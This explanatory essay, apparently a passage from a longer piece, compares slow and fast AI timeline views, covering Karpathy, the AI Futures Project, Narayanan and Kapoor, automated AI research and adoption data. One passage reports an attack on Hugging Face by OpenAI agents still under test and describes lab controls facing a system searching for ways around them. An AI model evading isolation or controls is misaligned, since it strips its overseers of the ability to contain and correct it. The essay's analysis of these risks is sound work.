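Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who later led Tesla's work on self-driving, said on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in October 2025 that AGI was still about a decade away. He said that AI agents could not yet learn continually from their work or use a computer well enough to replace an employee. At Tesla he had also seen how long it takes to make something reliable. In his experience, each additional nine of reliability, such as going from 90 percent to 99 percent or from 99 to 99.9, takes about the same amount of work.

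In January 2026, Karpathy wrote that agents were doing about 80 percent of his coding, up from about 20 percent in November. That is a large change in a few weeks in one of the jobs he knows best. It does not show that he was wrong about AGI, because coding is only one kind of work and he was still checking the results.

Karpathy's estimate does not support the too-far-off argument. If AGI is ten years away and safety research takes 25, as in the earlier illustration, researchers are already 15 years late. Karpathy also said on the podcast that he expected people to gradually lose control and understanding of AI as they handed more and more over to it. People call him a sceptic mainly because others in San Francisco at the time expected AGI in two or three years.

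### Danger before adoption

The AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, answered Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). It argues that the boldest users, not the most cautious, determine how fast AI spreads. A hospital may spend years deciding whether to buy a sepsis program while its doctors ask ChatGPT for advice on their phones. It cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors said they used ChatGPT for clinical decisions.

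Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter gives a much lower figure. In an American Medical Association survey, about 12 percent of doctors had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent the year before. The two surveys had different questions and respondents, and "clinical decisions" could include looking up a dose. Neither figure shows how often doctors followed the advice, which matters most for safety.

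The AI Futures Project also disputes the speed limit on learning. Self-driving cars needed two decades, but a teenager can learn to drive in a few months. This shows that the world does not prevent faster learning, although the teenager has already spent sixteen years learning how the world works. Future AI might need much less practice than present systems.

Their more important reply is that AI could help build better AI before shops, schools and hospitals change anything. In their scenario, AI companies are among the first to rely on AI, along with governments and armed forces. A few thousand researchers who already understand the technology could use it to build a better model, which would then help them build the next.

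The attack on Hugging Face shows that AI agents can cause harm before customers adopt them, because OpenAI was still testing the agents involved. This counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it. They could fairly reply that better isolation, one of the ordinary controls they recommend, might have prevented the attack. But those controls would have to work inside the laboratory, against a system that is searching for ways around them.

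Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI working on its own design would lead to superintelligence, because better design cannot remove external obstacles such as the need for real-world data. Yet they acknowledge in the newsletter that "our whole thesis might be wrong", and that this is more likely if AI does learn to improve itself. *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 reply, makes the related objection that AI's later effects need not arrive gradually even if its first ones do.

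### Is AI speeding up AI research?

*When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes two ways to interpret what is happening in AI laboratories. Some observers see the early stages of the feedback loop that I. J. Good called an "intelligence explosion" in the 1960s, while others see researchers using a new tool. Better measurements would help decide between these interpretations, but most of the available figures come from the AI companies themselves.

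Anthropic said in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code the company added to its products and systems in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. In a post that September, Anthropic said Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make those ratings.

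An 80 percent share of the code does not mean that research is five times faster, because researchers also have to choose questions, wait for experiments and interpret the results. If AI does a share *p* of the work and does it *k* times faster, and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job goes faster by a factor of

1 ÷ (1 − *p* + *p*/*k*)

If coding takes up 30 percent of researchers' time and AI makes it ten times faster, research as a whole goes about 1.4 times faster. If AI speeds up 90 percent of the work tenfold, research goes 5.3 times faster, and if it speeds up all of the work, research goes 10 times faster. Most of the gain comes when people are no longer needed for the last few tasks. Experts who expect superintelligence soon and experts who expect it to take decades can therefore agree that AI speeds up research modestly today. They disagree about whether AI will take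 over those last tasks soon and whether experiments will still be slow if it does.

METR's rough estimate that Anthropic's pace had doubled is more useful than a count of lines of code because it is directly about progress. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern" able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reported that people had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

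Outside researchers tested AI on something closer to a whole research project. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions from two unpublished papers. According to R&D World, each agent had six days, a $3,000 budget for using AI models, computing credits and web access. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering. The researchers who wrote the two papers judged the results and rejected both. Two papers are too few to estimate a success rate, and the judges may have preferred their own approach. Still, the outcome fits the view that AI is much better at carrying out research than at deciding what is worth finding.

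Some people inside the industry expect that gap to close quickly. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called this a "reluctant view" in *Automating AI Research* (2026) because its implications were so large. The Decoder reported that he saw a roughly 60 percent chance that an AI system would build its successor with no human involvement by the end of 2028. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026) predicted that each leading laboratory's effective workforce would grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands as it added AI workers. However, research output will not grow in proportion to the workforce if all the workers have to wait for the same computers.

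Outside the laboratories, AI adoption has been closer to what Narayanan and Kapoor expected. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (August 2026) draws on Census survey data in which the share of American firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 percent in eight months. At that rate, the share would take nearly five more years to reach half, although adoption often speeds up partway through.

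Large companies are adopting AI faster, but the results so far are smaller than their spending might suggest. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40 percent of firms with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier. The share reporting any effect on profits stayed at 37 percent. In software, MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) described research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang in which AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, and downloads did not rise to match. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted this kind of bottleneck, since writing more code does not increase demand for the software.

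These adoption figures are good evidence against sudden mass unemployment but weaker evidence against loss of control, because an AI company could automate its own research before most other firms had adopted AI.

### From centuries to decades

*Lab vs. Life*, Second Thoughts' comparison of the two camps, remarks that slow timelines "ain't what they used to be". Brooks spoke of centuries in 2014. Karpathy spoke of a decade, and Narayanan and Kapoor speak of decades for AI's effects on the economy. They expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years, which is the longest period they mention but a more limited claim.

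The sceptics also rely less than they did on what machines cannot do. In November 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote a joint essay for Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, with the security researcher Nicholas Carlini and three people who wrote *AI 2027*. All six thought it possible that by 2027 or 2028 a single AI system would match or beat the best people on most existing tests, perhaps including ARC-AGI-3. Ten months later, GPT-6 Astra came very close to matching the best people on ARC-AGI-3 with the help of OpenAI's own software.

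Narayanan and Kapoor had allowed for such results, so they do not have to change their minds about adoption. But this also makes their view hard to test with benchmarks, though they offer other tests. Both camps agreed that AI would not be a normal technology if "strong AGI", able to do virtually everything people can do but faster and more cheaply, were in use within a decade. Both also said they would not be very surprised if AI still could not reliably book a flight to Paris at the end of 2029.

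They agreed almost completely on safety research. All six wrote that nobody has solved the problem of aligning AI with human values, that current systems will remain misaligned in ways that tests sometimes miss, and that it is important to invest in research on aligning both current and future systems. They named specific subjects, such as how neural networks work internally and how to monitor a model's written reasoning. They also agreed that AI should not control critical systems, and that a company rapidly improving its AI in secret would be dangerous.

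Narayanan and Kapoor still disagree with *AI 2027* about what alignment research can achieve. They think it helps, but rely more on limiting what AI systems can do. *AI 2027* predicts that those limits will fail once AI is far more capable than people, so it treats alignment as essential. A funder who sided with Narayanan and Kapoor might therefore spend more on security and monitoring, and less on giving a superintelligence the right goals.

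The larger dispute is now over how fast to build AI. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July that the AI Futures Project wanted to delay superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, making laboratories disclose more and spreading power across more companies and countries. Narayanan and Kapoor also favour disclosure and a wider spread of power, but a deliberate slowdown would need international enforcement of a kind they consider unworkable.
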